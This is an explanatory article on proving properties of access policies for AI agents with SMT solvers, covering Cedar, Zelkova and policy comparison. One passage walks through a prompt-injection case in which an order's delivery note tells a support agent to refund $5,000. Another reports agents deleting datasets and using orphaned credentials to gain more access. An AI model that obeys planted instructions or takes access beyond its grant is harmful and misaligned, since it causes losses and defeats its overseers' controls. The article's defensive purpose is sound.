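# Formal verification of access-control policies in zero-trust networks that govern AI agents

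## How zero-trust networks decide on an AI agent's requests

Formal verification of an access-control policy uses mathematical logic to prove what the policy allows and denies for every possible request. A policy is a set of rules that determines whether a computer system allows a request. Each request consists of who is asking, for which action, on which resource, and in which context, such as the time, the state of the device or the amount of money involved. Organisations have long written such rules for employees and ordinary programs, and now also write them for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Because nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, the policy is often the only exact statement of what the agent is allowed to do.

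Many of these policies belong to zero-trust networks, which check all requests against a policy, even those from inside the network. Older corporate networks put a firewall at the edge and gave anyone inside it broad access, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move easily from machine to machine. The Jericho Forum, a security group, publicised the idea behind zero trust in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the name while at the research firm Forrester. The usual reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-207.

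### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a support employee opens a customer's order from a laptop at home. The request first reaches the policy enforcement point, which lets requests through or blocks them. The enforcement point passes the request to the policy administrator, which works with the policy engine. The engine decides whether to grant access by applying the organisation's policy to what the organisation knows at that moment, such as whose account this is, whether the laptop has its security patches, and whether an attack is under way. It then logs the result.

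The administrator carries out the engine's decision. If the engine grants the request, the administrator generates any credential the session needs and configures the enforcement point to open a path to the resource, here the order database. If the engine denies the request or later revokes access, the administrator signals the enforcement point to shut the connection. Rose and colleagues group the engine and the administrator as the policy decision point, and some products build them as a single service. NIST and 24 collaborators have implemented the design with commercial products, building 19 example architectures for a practice guide.

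An enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own position in the network, so its placement matters a good deal. Rose and colleagues compare it to airport screening, where all passengers and staff in the boarding area are trusted because they have passed the checkpoint. That trusted area should be as small as possible, which in a network means placing the enforcement point close to each resource.

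The same publication is less strict about timing. It defines zero trust in terms of "per-request" decisions, but one of its seven tenets grants access per session and allows that the requester may have been checked only "sometime recently". The difference is small for a person reading a few orders. But an agent can make hundreds of calls in one session, and a rule about refund size works only if the decision point checks each refund.

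### Roles, attributes, and rules that conflict

The simplest policies are role-based. An administrator gives each person a role, such as "support staff", and gives each role a list of permissions. Such a policy is easy to read but coarse, because everyone in support gets the same access to every order. Attribute-based rules instead compare properties of the requester, the resource and the context, as in "the employee's region equals the order's region". Rose and colleagues define policy as access rules over attributes that an organisation assigns to subjects, data and applications. Under this definition, a role is one such attribute.

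Attribute-based rules are more precise, but nobody can determine the effect of one just by reading it. Who gets access also depends on data held elsewhere and on how the rule combines with other rules.

Two conventions govern the combining in many policy systems. Under default deny, the system refuses a request that no rule permits. And a forbid rule overrides a permit rule, so a single matching prohibition defeats any number of permissions. Put together, the system allows a request exactly when at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. (Some systems work differently. Many firewalls read their rules from the top and obey the first match.)

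Under this definition, the order of the rules doesn't matter. Adding a permit rule can only widen access, and adding a forbid rule can only narrow it. A request needs to match only one of the permit rules, so a rule that permits refunds up to $200 doesn't cap refunds at that amount, because another permit rule may allow larger ones.

### When the requester is an AI agent

In principle, an AI agent fits the architecture without changes, because Rose and colleagues already use "subject" to include applications and other non-human entities. (Their term "device agent" refers to software on a laptop that connects it to the network, not to AI.) An AI agent differs from other subjects in how it comes to make its requests.

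An agent is a fairly ordinary program wrapped around a language model. The program sends the model a task, the conversation so far, and a list of tools with a description of each. The model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments, such as `issue_refund` with order A-1042 and amount 150. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model. A single task may take many turns of this loop, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

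Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside services. For permissions, MCP relies on OAuth, an older standard in which a server issues tokens that give their holder access to particular services. Traditional tokens describe this access in broad, fixed categories called scopes, so a scope might cover "refunds" without specifying an amount. According to NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, concern about broad scopes led to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows finer and more dynamic permissions. Another specification, AuthZEN, standardises how applications request access decisions from an external decision point.

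A tool call already closely resembles a policy request. The tool is the action, the order is the resource, and the amount is part of the context. A gateway, an enforcement point between agents and their tools, can therefore intercept the call, look up any missing attributes, obtain a decision, and forward or refuse the call, all without relying on the model.

That independence is valuable because a model's next action is hard to predict. An engineer can read a conventional refund script and list every call it could make, but an agent's code is much less informative because it is a loop that passes along whatever call the model produces. The model's choice of call depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no one knows how to turn those numbers into a list of future actions. Most agents also sample the model's output from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead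 to different calls. Switching off the randomness does not help much, because the input will include text that does not exist yet, such as next week's customer emails.

Some of that text may be hostile. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. A customer might write in an order's delivery note that support owes them $5,000 and must refund it at once. When the agent reads the order, the model receives the note in the same stream of text as the employee's instructions, with no dependable boundary between the two, and may comply. Booth and colleagues ask for controls that prevent injection, and separately for controls that reduce the damage once an injection has worked. An access policy is the second kind of control. The gateway applies the same test to the refund whether it came from the employee, the delivery note, or a mistake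 by the model.

An agent can do damage even when no attacker is involved. NIST describes agents with broad access that try several paths to a goal and end up deleting entire datasets or codebases. It also warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access.

### What NIST and the vendors now recommend

The concept paper opened NIST's work on the subject in February 2026. In it, NIST asked the public, among other questions, how to establish least privilege, the practice of granting only the access a task needs, for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Least privilege for a script is the set of calls in its code, but an agent has no such list, so the policy's author has to decide what would be acceptable. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's 2026 conference talk, *Advancing Standards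 for Agent Identity*.

The August post, which draws on those comments, mainly recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. People commonly give the agent their own password instead. The decision point then cannot distinguish the agent from the employee, so no rule can treat the two differently. NIST also warns against long-lived keys, which work for anyone who obtains them, and against asking a human to approve too much, since people who face constant prompts learn to click "allow" without reading.

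In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts in October. The larger project is still at an early stage. In November the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". The page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, using "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper has "AI". The practice guide that the concept paper promised as the final product has not yet appeared.

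Industry recommendations are similar. VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), sponsored by Cisco, which sells identity products, calls for discovery of the agents already running, credentials tied to hardware, a continuous record of what each agent did, and authorization of individual actions. Cisco has a commercial interest in this advice, but the last recommendation is right, and it is stricter than the 2020 tenet of granting access per session. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry framework, also treats agents as identities in their own right. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies recommend giving every agent a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges. A 2025 white paper by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains one of the standards that MCP uses, is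 more cautious about the long run. It lists delegated authority and access control at scale among the problems that highly autonomous agents will raise.

There is broad agreement, mostly about how to get a well-formed request to the decision point, one that identifies the agent, whom it is acting for, and its credential. The policy then determines whether the decision point gives the answer its owners wanted. Booth and colleagues put about two dozen questions to the public, but none is about how an organisation would know that a policy allows only what its writers meant.

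### A support agent and its four rules

In a small example of this difficulty, a customer-support agent acts for an employee and has three tools: `read_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Every call specifies an order, which is the resource, and a refund call also specifies the amount. The gateway looks up the rest in the company's records: the employee's region, the order's region, whether the order is frozen (for suspected fraud, for instance), and whether a manager has approved the refund. The policy has four rules.

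- **P1** permits refunds of at most $200.
- **P2** permits refunds that a manager approved.
- **P3** permits access, through any of the three tools, when the employee and the order are in the same region.
- **F1** forbids everything on frozen orders.

If the agent asks to refund $150 on an order in another region, P1 matches and F1 does not, so the gateway allows the call. If the agent then tries to read the same order, the gateway refuses, because P1 and P2 cover only refunds and P3 requires matching regions. The agent can therefore refund an order it is not allowed to read. Probably nobody intended that, though each rule seems sensible by itself.

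P2 also shows a limit on what a policy can check. The decision point treats an approval as a recorded fact, either true or false, so the record is true even if the manager clicked "allow" out of habit.

### Three activities called verification

People in this field use the word "verification" for at least three different things.

One way to check the policy is to test it. The company's engineers write sample requests, decide what the answer to each should be, and run them against the policy. They might try a $150 refund in the employee's own region (allow), a $5,000 refund with a manager's approval (allow), a $5,000 refund without approval in another region (deny), and a $150 refund on a frozen order (deny). The four-rule policy gives the expected answer every time. Testing takes little effort and catches many errors, but it covers only the requests that somebody thought of.

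Another is the decision point's evaluation of a single request at run time, which is what zero-trust vendors generally mean by "continuous verification". Suppose the agent, following the planted delivery note, requests a $5,000 refund without approval on an order in the employee's region. The decision point finds that P3 matches and F1 does not, so it allows the refund. The mistake is in the policy, which the decision point evaluated correctly.

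The third activity, formal verification, means proving a statement about all requests before the policy goes into force. The company might want to prove that every refund above $200 that the policy allows has a manager's approval. Under these four rules, a refund decision depends on only four yes-or-no facts, which make sixteen combinations: whether the amount is at most $200, whether a manager approved, whether the regions match, and whether the order is frozen. The policy denies all eight combinations in which the order is frozen. Of the other eight, it denies only the one in which the refund is above $200, no manager approved, and the regions differ. The seven it allows include the case of the $5,000 refund from the delivery note, which has no manager's approval. That refund is a counterexample, a concrete request that shows the statement is false.

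If P3 covered only `read_order` and `send_email`, the statement would be true and easy to prove. An allowed refund must match a permit rule, and only P1 and P2 would apply to refunds. P1 does not match refunds above $200, so an allowed refund above that amount would have to match P2, which requires approval.

Sixteen cases are few enough to check by hand, but the number doubles with every independent condition. Thirty conditions make more than a billion combinations, so people use a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The reasoning does not depend on any assumption about the model, so it covers a hijacked agent's requests as fully as those of a well-behaved one. However, the rules would still allow a $150 refund to a customer who does not deserve it.

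## Translating a policy into logic and checking it with a solver

Checking the support agent's policy by hand took only sixteen cases because every condition was a yes or no. But the refund amount is actually a number, and larger policies also compare names, network addresses and group memberships, so they cover too many requests to list. A solver instead treats the request as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out whether any value would violate the property that the company wants to prove.

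### The refund policy as a formula

A policy can be written as a function, allow(r), that is true when the policy allows request r and false when it denies r. The decision depends on the action, the amount in dollars and the same three yes-or-no facts as before: whether there is approval, whether the regions match and whether the order is frozen. Each rule becomes a condition on these values.

- **P1(r):** action = `issue_refund` and amount ≤ 200
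- **P2(r):** action = `issue_refund` and approved
- **P3(r):** same region
- **F1(r):** frozen

P3 has no condition on the action because it covers all three tools. With default deny and overriding forbid rules, the conditions combine like this:

```
allow(r) = (P1(r) or P2(r) or P3(r)) and not F1(r)
```

The company wants to prove that, for every request r, if the policy allows r and r is a refund above $200, then a manager approved it. No program can try every r, since the amounts have no upper limit. But the statement is false exactly when some request is an exception to it, so it is enough to search for an exception:

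```
allow(r) and action = issue_refund and amount > 200 and not approved
```

The core of the method is to negate the property and search for a request that satisfies the negation. This also works outside access control. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a paper on proving that control systems are stable and safe, uses the same reasoning. If no values satisfy the negated condition, there is no counterexample, so the original condition holds.

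Solvers read such queries in a standard language, SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before the things it applies to. The complete query is short:

```
(declare-datatype Action ((read_order) (issue_refund) (send_email)))
(declare-const action Action)
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const approved Bool)
(declare-const same_region Bool)
(declare-const frozen Bool)

(define-fun P1 () Bool (and (= action issue_refund) (<= amount 200)))
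(define-fun P2 () Bool (and (= action issue_refund) approved))
(define-fun P3 () Bool same_region)
(define-fun F1 () Bool frozen)

(assert (and (or P1 P2 P3) (not F1)))
(assert (and (= action issue_refund) (> amount 200) (not approved)))
(check-sat)
```

The first `assert` line requires that the policy allow the request, and the second requires that the request violate the property. The last line makes the solver check whether any values satisfy both.

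### How the solver finds a $201 refund

The simplest solvers handle only unknowns that are true or false. They solve Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true when the formula joins such unknowns with "and", "or" and "not". A SAT solver sets one unknown, works out which other values that choice forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records which choices caused the contradiction, and one such record can rule out millions of combinations without trying each one. Some formulas still take exponentially long, but formulas from access policies are usually much easier, as Amazon's timings below show.

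A SAT solver cannot reason about the refund amount because it treats "amount ≤ 200" and "amount > 200" as unrelated unknowns and could set both to true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver adds procedures for particular kinds of data, such as integers or text. The SAT part proposes which conditions are true, and the integer part checks whether any number fits the proposal. If none does, the solver adds a constraint that rules out the conflicting combination and continues the search.

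In the refund query, the constraints determine almost every value. The amount is above 200, so P1 cannot match, and there is no approval, so P2 cannot match either. At least one permit rule must match, so it has to be P3, which requires the regions to be the same. F1 must not match, so the order is not frozen. These constraints don't conflict, and the integer part only has to supply a number above 200. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable" with example values, such as a refund of $201 without approval on an unfrozen order in the employee's region. Any larger amount would also work, including the $5,000 from the planted delivery note, but the solver finds the problem without anyone having to think of that note first.

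The counterexample leads straight to P3. In Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed, the rule might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { context.employee_region == resource.region };
```

The word `action` on its own matches every action. Whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking about reading orders and forgot to limit it. The repaired rule names the tools it covers:

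```
permit (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"read_order", Action::"send_email"],
  resource
)
when { context.employee_region == resource.region };
```

The engineer now runs the same query against the repaired policy. An allowed request must match a permit rule, but every permit rule now conflicts with the query. P1 conflicts on the amount, P2 on the approval, and the repaired P3 on the action. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property for every amount above $200. P1 still permits small refunds in any region.

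A solver may also return "unknown" or run until its time limit, and neither result shows whether the property holds. Even if the solver found no violation before timing out, there may be one in the part it had not yet searched, so a company that checks policies before deployment should treat either result as a failed check.

Even a definite answer depends on which requests the formula includes. In the query above, the amount can be any integer, and P1 permits a refund of −$50. If the company tried to prove that every allowed refund is positive, the solver would return that refund as a counterexample. This is a real problem if the gateway accepts negative amounts, and a false alarm if it rejects them earlier. The engineer can exclude them by adding "amount > 0" to the query, but if the gateway does accept them, the proof will miss requests that can occur. A check is sound if it never reports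 a false property as proved, and complete if it never reports a violation that cannot occur. Including impossible requests can make the check incomplete. Leaving out possible requests is worse for security because it can make the check unsound.

### Text, addresses, missing data and groups

The refund query needs only a theory of integers. Most real policies need several theories, and it is easy to make mistakes when translating the rules into them. A well-documented example is Zelkova, the tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to check its customers' access policies, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Within a single policy, AWS combines rules just as the refund policy does, so Zelkova's formula has the same form. The conditions in those rules are mostly about text, often with wildcards, such as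 `cs240/*` for every file in a course folder.

Zelkova translates a simple pattern into statements about how a text begins, what it contains and how it ends. The pattern `ab*bc` becomes "begins with ab, ends with bc, and is not abc". The exclusion is needed because "abc" meets the first two conditions but does not match the pattern, which requires two b's. Without it, a deny rule using this pattern would cover "abc" in the formula but not in the running system, and the solver could "prove" that the policy blocks a request that it actually allows.

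Network addresses need another theory, the theory of bit-vectors, which are fixed-length sequences of bits. The range 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33.0, while 11.22.0.0/16 fixes only the first 16. Zelkova translates both ranges into conditions on 32 bits, and a solver can then prove that every address in the first range is also in the second.

How a rule handles missing data can change who it lets in. Backes and colleagues give two policies for a message queue that both let anyone send a message if its source meets a condition. In the first policy, the source must be a particular topic. The second adds the prefix `ForAllValues`, which changes the condition to "if the request includes a source, it is that topic". A request without a source satisfies this condition, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova marks the second policy as open to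 the world and the first as closed. A tool that only searches the text for wildcards would treat them alike, because both contain the same wildcard for "any user". All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), a plain-language account of Zelkova, makes the same contrast between proofs and pattern matching.

A computer's integers, unlike those of mathematics, have a largest value, so Preiner (2024), in *Challenges in Bit-Vector Reasoning*, calls bit-vectors their natural representation in software. Cedar's integers have 64 bits. Suppose a forbid rule blocks refunds when the amount plus a fee exceeds $10,000, and an agent requests the largest amount that fits in 64 bits. Adding the fee overflows, and Cedar reports an error. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the authorizer ignores a policy that produces an error, so the forbid rule has no effect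 and a permit rule such as P2 can allow the refund. The payment system would presumably reject such an amount, but the policy does not. A formula over mathematical integers would miss this case. Cedar's translation, as Torlak (2026) describes it in *SymCert*, uses bit-vectors and treats an error as a separate outcome, so a solver can find the overflow.

Groups are harder to translate. An order might belong to Bavaria, which belongs to Germany, which belongs to Europe, and a rule might permit access to every order in Europe. Cedar's translation represents this hierarchy with functions that map each item to the set of groups above it. The solver can choose these functions freely, as it chose the amount of $201, so it can construct a hierarchy that could not exist and report a false counterexample. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a condition that can be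 met only if team A is in team B and team B is in team A, a loop that no real hierarchy contains.

Two constraints would rule out such loops: no team is above itself, and a team inside a second team is also inside every group that contains the second team. Stating them for all teams makes the problem undecidable, so the solver may time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues instead apply the constraints only to the entities that a policy's expressions refer to. The condition `principal in resource.readers`, for example, involves only the requester, the resource and the resource's group of readers. Constraining those three is enough, because the policy's result cannot depend on any other part of the hierarchy. The solver then gets a finite list of constraints on specific entities, and loops no longer cause false alarms.

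### Why the policy language matters

A question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the correct answer. No algorithm can determine, for every access policy written in a general-purpose language such as Python, whether the policy ever allows a given request. Tools can still analyse many such policies, but any new rule might be one that the tool cannot handle. A restricted policy language can make the question decidable by leaving out the features that make the analysis impossible.

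Amazon designed the policy language Cedar to be expressive, fast, safe and analysable, but Cutler and colleagues observe that expressiveness conflicts with the other three goals. Cedar therefore has no general loops, and evaluating a policy cannot change any data. A policy can multiply a number only by a constant, match text only against simple wildcard patterns, and search only through sets and the hierarchy of groups.

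Cedar also uses a schema, which lists the kinds of things in the application, their attributes, and which actions apply to them. A validator checks each policy against the schema, and would reject a rule that compares a region with a number, or one that reads an optional attribute without first testing that it is present. According to Cedar's documentation, the symbolic compiler, which translates policies for the solver, accepts only policies that have passed this type check, so it can give each unknown the right type. Numbers become 64-bit vectors, text becomes strings, and an attribute that may be absent becomes a value with an explicit "none" case.

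The resulting translation is sound, complete and decidable, which Cutler and colleagues describe as a first for a non-trivial policy language. For a query like the one about large refunds, "unsatisfiable" means that no combination of request and data fitting the schema violates the property, and "satisfiable" means that at least one such combination does. The solver can still run out of time, since decidable problems can be slow to solve. The guarantee also depends on the translation being correct, which Cedar's developers have since proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

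These restrictions prevent Cedar from expressing some sensible rules. "Refund no more than the total price of the returned items" requires adding up a list of any length, which Cedar cannot do because it has no loops. The application has to compute the total and pass it to Cedar as a single number. The solver then treats the total as an arbitrary value, so the proof covers the comparison but not the addition. Any restricted language leaves some logic to application code, where the solver cannot check it.

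The designers of Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, made the opposite choice. Rego descends from Datalog, a logic-based query language, and lets authors write recursive rules and define their own ways of combining them. Even "allow" and "deny" have no built-in meaning. Cutler and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so a dependable analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. This difficulty applies to the full language. A team that uses only simple comparisons could translate its Rego rules into the same kind of formula as the refund policy, but Rego would not prevent a colleague from later adding a more complex rule.

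XACML, an older standard with an XML syntax, falls in between. It has typed operators and built-in permit and deny rules, and several research groups have analysed parts of it. Cutler and colleagues found no analysis that was both sound and complete for the whole language. They are Cedar's own developers and admit that parts of their comparison are subjective, but the point about Datalog is a mathematical result.

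Cedar's restrictions also make decisions faster. On three sample applications, Cutler and colleagues measured median decision times 43 to 81 times shorter than Rego's. This difference matters little for AI agents, because a language model typically takes seconds to choose its next tool call, and Rego's median was only 676 microseconds even in the largest file-sharing test. For a company that governs agents, being able to prove things about the policy is a much better reason to choose Cedar.

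### From Margrave to Amazon's production checks

Margrave, which Fisler, Krishnamurthi and two colleagues presented in 2005, was an early tool of this kind. It converted policies into decision diagrams instead of using an SMT solver. A decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to an answer such as "permit" or "deny". Merging identical branches can make a diagram far smaller than the full table of combinations. A diagram for the refund policy could begin with "is the order frozen?" and settle eight of the sixteen cases at once. Margrave's analysis was sound, according to Cutler and colleagues, but covered only a limited subset of XACML.

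Hughes and Bultan later translated a different subset of XACML into SAT. They bounded the problem to make it finite. Backes and colleagues object that this makes the analysis unsound, because a violation may lie beyond the bound.

Zelkova brought the method to ordinary cloud customers. It shows users of Amazon's storage service which of their storage areas are public, and it runs again when someone changes a policy. Wildcards make the problem it solves PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Real policies turned out to be much easier than the worst case. Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read and translate the policies. Because the questions came from production use, this is strong evidence that the method is practical.

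Backes and colleagues found that a small change in the encoding could turn a quickly solved problem into one that never finished. Z3 and CVC4, two general-purpose solvers, could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because the first wildcard in the second pattern can match the extra b. Amazon therefore built an extension of Z3 that converts patterns into finite automata, simple machines that read a text one character at a time. Zelkova runs all three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. The extension was fastest in only 525 of two million checks, but often in cases where the other two would never have finished. If every solver runs out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot translate, it returns "unknown".

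In 2018 Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day. Whalen later reported in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that Amazon was using SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day. That figure also includes checks of networks, code and hardware, so it does not show how much policy checking grew. Still, a company would be unlikely to run solvers this often if they frequently failed to return an answer.

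However, a single policy often does not determine access on its own. AWS attaches policies to users, resources and entire organisations, and its authorization engine combines them in complicated ways. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that requests read access to a storage area in account 222. The storage area's policy grants access to account 111 but does not mention Ace, while Ace's own policy permits the reading. AWS allows the request because the grant to the account lets the account's administrator pass the access on to Ace. A tool that checked the two policies separately, and required both to allow Ace, would wrongly report that Ace has no access.

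Barnett and colleagues therefore model the delegation explicitly. Their formula evaluates the storage area's policy twice, once with Ace as the requester and once with the account, and also requires Ace's own policy to allow the request. The larger formulas take somewhat longer to check. Across one million requests to the tool, the median response took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349. Amazon uses the tool internally for about two million requests a week.

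Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar's compiler on three sample applications: one modelled on GitHub's repositories, one on Google Drive's shared folders, and TinyTodo, a small to-do list program. In each, they split policies that listed several actions into one policy per action, then used the solver to check whether the old and new versions allowed the same requests. They also tried a faulty variant in which the old version covered an extra action that the new one missed. Each figure below is a median of 50 runs, with the translation time first and the solving time second.

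| Application | Correct change | Faulty change |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub example | 27.1 + 33.8 ms | 29.9 + 40.9 ms |
| Google Drive example | 16.4 + 28.9 ms | 19.6 + 34.9 ms |
| TinyTodo | 52.2 + 67.4 ms | 56.2 + 77.3 ms |

The faulty versions take longer because they have one more action, and the compiler calls the solver once for each action. All the times are short enough to run the check whenever an engineer saves a policy. But the applications are small, and the figures do not show how the times grow for an organisation with thousands of policies.

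Outside developers had no ready-made way to run such checks until June 2025, when Amazon released the compiler and a command-line tool as open source under the name Cedar Analysis. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes tools that compare two sets of policies and find rules that have no effect. A version of the compiler in Rust, the language of Cedar's production code, followed in November 2025. *AutoCedar* (2026) has a language model write Cedar policies and uses the compiler to check the drafts. NVIDIA includes formal policy verification in OpenShell, its software for running AI agents in restricted environments.

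Torlak reports the most recent measurements, from a demonstration tool that applies several verified checks to example applications. Each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight sets of policies. Eight sets are too few to estimate how common mistakes are in companies' own policies, but these were published examples, which presumably had more readers than most internal policies.

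## What can be proved about one policy, and about a change of policy

A solver finds only the mistakes that somebody has written as a formula. So far the refund agent's company has written one, for a large refund without approval. The repair to P3 ruled that out, but the policy may be wrong in other ways. Most common mistakes have a standard formula. Similar formulas compare the old and new versions of a policy to show what a change would let the agent do.

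### Requirements on every allowed request

The requirement on large refunds is an invariant, a statement that must hold for every request the policy allows. If `safe(r)` stands for the company's requirement, the statement and the search for an exception look like this:

```
for every r:   allow(r) implies safe(r)
search for:    allow(r) and not safe(r)
```

For large refunds, `safe(r)` means "r is not a refund above $200, or a manager approved it". A counterexample is a single request, such as the $201 refund that the solver found under the original P3.

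Some requirements involve two requests at once. The agent can still refund $150 on an order in another region, although it isn't allowed to read that order. To rule this out, the company could require that the agent may read any order it may refund. If `c` stands for everything in a request except the action, the requirement is:

```
for every c:   allow(issue_refund, c) implies allow(read_order, c)
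```

The solver's formula now contains the policy twice, once for each action, with the same facts about the order in both. The counterexample is a pair of requests about the same order, a refund that the policy allows and a read that it denies. The company could widen P3 so that the agent can read orders everywhere, or add a region condition to P1 and P2. Either change makes the statement true, and the choice depends on which access the company intends to allow.

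### Rules that conflict or do nothing

A permit rule and a forbid rule conflict when some request matches both. For P2 and F1, the solver searches for `P2(r) and F1(r)` and returns an approved refund on a frozen order. The forbid rule wins, so the policy refuses the refund, which may surprise a manager who expected an approval to outrank the freeze. But an overlap isn't an error in itself. Under default deny, a forbid rule has an effect only where it overlaps with a permit rule. A tool that reported every overlap would mostly report forbid rules that work as intended. (Firewalls that obey the first match need more care, because swapping two overlapping rules can change the decision.)

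A more useful check looks for a permit rule that a forbid rule cancels completely. Suppose the company wants customers to know why an order is on hold, and adds a rule P4 that permits emails about frozen orders. F1 still forbids those emails, so the search for a request `r` that satisfies `P4(r) and not F1(r)` finds nothing, and P4 has no effect. Because the lack of a solution reveals the mistake, the engineer gets the names of the two rules instead of the example request that a violated invariant would produce.

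AWS includes this check in Cedar Analysis, along with one for permit rules whose conditions contradict each other and one for "shadowed" permits, which another permit rule already covers. A shadowed rule often means that its author misunderstood the policy. If someone adds a rule that permits refunds of at most $50, P1 already covers it, so the search for a request that matches the new rule but not P1 finds nothing. Deleting the new rule would not change which requests are allowed, but its author probably wanted to lower the limit to $50, and the agent can still refund $200.

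Several rules can also cover another one together. Take a rule that permits refunds if they are at most $100 or have a manager's approval. P1 doesn't cover it, because P1 doesn't match an approved refund of $5,000, and P2 doesn't cover it, because P2 doesn't match an unapproved refund of $80. Between them they cover everything. AWS describes its check as a comparison of one permit with another, which would miss this case. A more general test removes the rule and searches for a request on which the decision changes:

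```
allow(r) and not allow_without_rule(r)
```

If the search finds nothing, the permit rule is redundant. Otherwise, the solver returns a request that only this rule permits, which is useful to show anyone who wants to delete the rule.

The company can check whether a policy denies every request by searching for one that satisfies `allow(r)`, and whether it allows every request by searching for one that satisfies `not allow(r)`. Running the first search separately for each action can reveal that a policy blocks one action entirely. Suppose an engineer wants to forbid emails about orders in other regions but types `==` where the rule needs `!=`. The new rule forbids emails about orders in the employee's own region, which are the only emails that P3 permits. The agent can then send no email, although it can still read orders and issue refunds. Cedar Analysis reports such cases as "complete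 denials", for each combination of requester type, action and resource type.

### Least privilege needs a list of what the task needs

None of the company's refund requirements would catch the mistyped email rule. A policy that denies everything satisfies any invariant of the form "allow(r) implies safe(r)", because it allows no request that could violate the invariant. If a company checks only such invariants, its policy can pass every check and still block the requests its agent needs to make to do its work.

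The company therefore also has to check that the policy is sufficient, meaning that it allows every request a task needs. Suppose the agent's task is to handle complaints about late deliveries in the employee's region. It has to read the order, email the customer and refund up to $100:

```
needed(r) = same_region and not frozen and
            (action = read_order or action = send_email or
             (action = issue_refund and amount <= 100))

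search for:   needed(r) and not allow(r)
```

The search finds no request that the task needs and the repaired policy denies, so the policy is sufficient for the task. With the mistyped rule in place, the solver would return an email that the agent needs to send. If the company extended the task to cover for a neighbouring office during the holidays, the solver would return a request to read an order in another region.

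The reverse search, `allow(r) and not needed(r)`, finds access that the task doesn't need. The solver might return a $101 refund, or a $20 refund in another region. Least privilege means that neither search finds anything, so `allow` and `needed` cover exactly the same requests. Nobody can therefore say whether a policy grants least privilege until `needed` is written down. The same four rules are too generous for late deliveries, too strict for the holiday cover, and might be right for some other task.

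NIST's question about least privilege for agents is difficult because it requires a definition of `needed`. A log of past calls is a poor substitute, because it leaves out access that the task needs only rarely and includes calls that the agent made by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Deleting rules one at a time until any further deletion would break the task removes unnecessary rules but does not establish least privilege. A policy whose only rule permits everything would pass this test, because deleting that rule leaves the agent with no access.

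### Comparing two versions of a policy

When someone changes a policy, a solver can compare the versions without any list of requirements. Two searches are enough:

```
added:     allow_new(r) and not allow_old(r)
removed:   allow_old(r) and not allow_new(r)
```

If the first search finds nothing, every request that the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. This relation is called inclusion, and a counterexample to it is a newly allowed request. If neither search finds anything, the two policies are equivalent, however different their text. Cedar Analysis gives a name to each combination of results:

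| Does the new policy add requests? | Does it remove requests? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

Suppose the company raises the limit in P1 from $200 to $500. The formula for added requests simplifies to unapproved refunds of more than $200 and at most $500 on unfrozen orders, in any region. The search for removed requests finds nothing, so the new policy is more permissive. If the company also limits P1 to the employee's own region, the policies become incomparable, because the agent can no longer issue unapproved refunds of up to $200 in other regions.

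The simplified formula is much more informative than a single counterexample. A solver could return a refund of $201, which looks like a trivial change to someone who had been allowing $200. Excluding that amount might only produce $202. Adding "amount > 500" to the search is more useful. No request satisfies the combined conditions, which proves that the change adds no refund above $500.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting F1 shortens the policy but opens every frozen order. Engineers can also change access by accident when they tidy up a policy. AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing application in which one long rule lets users view and comment on their own photos, and on PNG and JPEG files that aren't private. An engineer splits it into a permit rule for owners, a permit rule for image files and a forbid rule for private files. Cedar Analysis reports the new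 version as less permissive for both viewing and commenting, because the forbid rule overrides the owners' permit and people can no longer view or comment on their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the rule for image files fixes this, and the tool then reports the corrected version as equivalent to the original.

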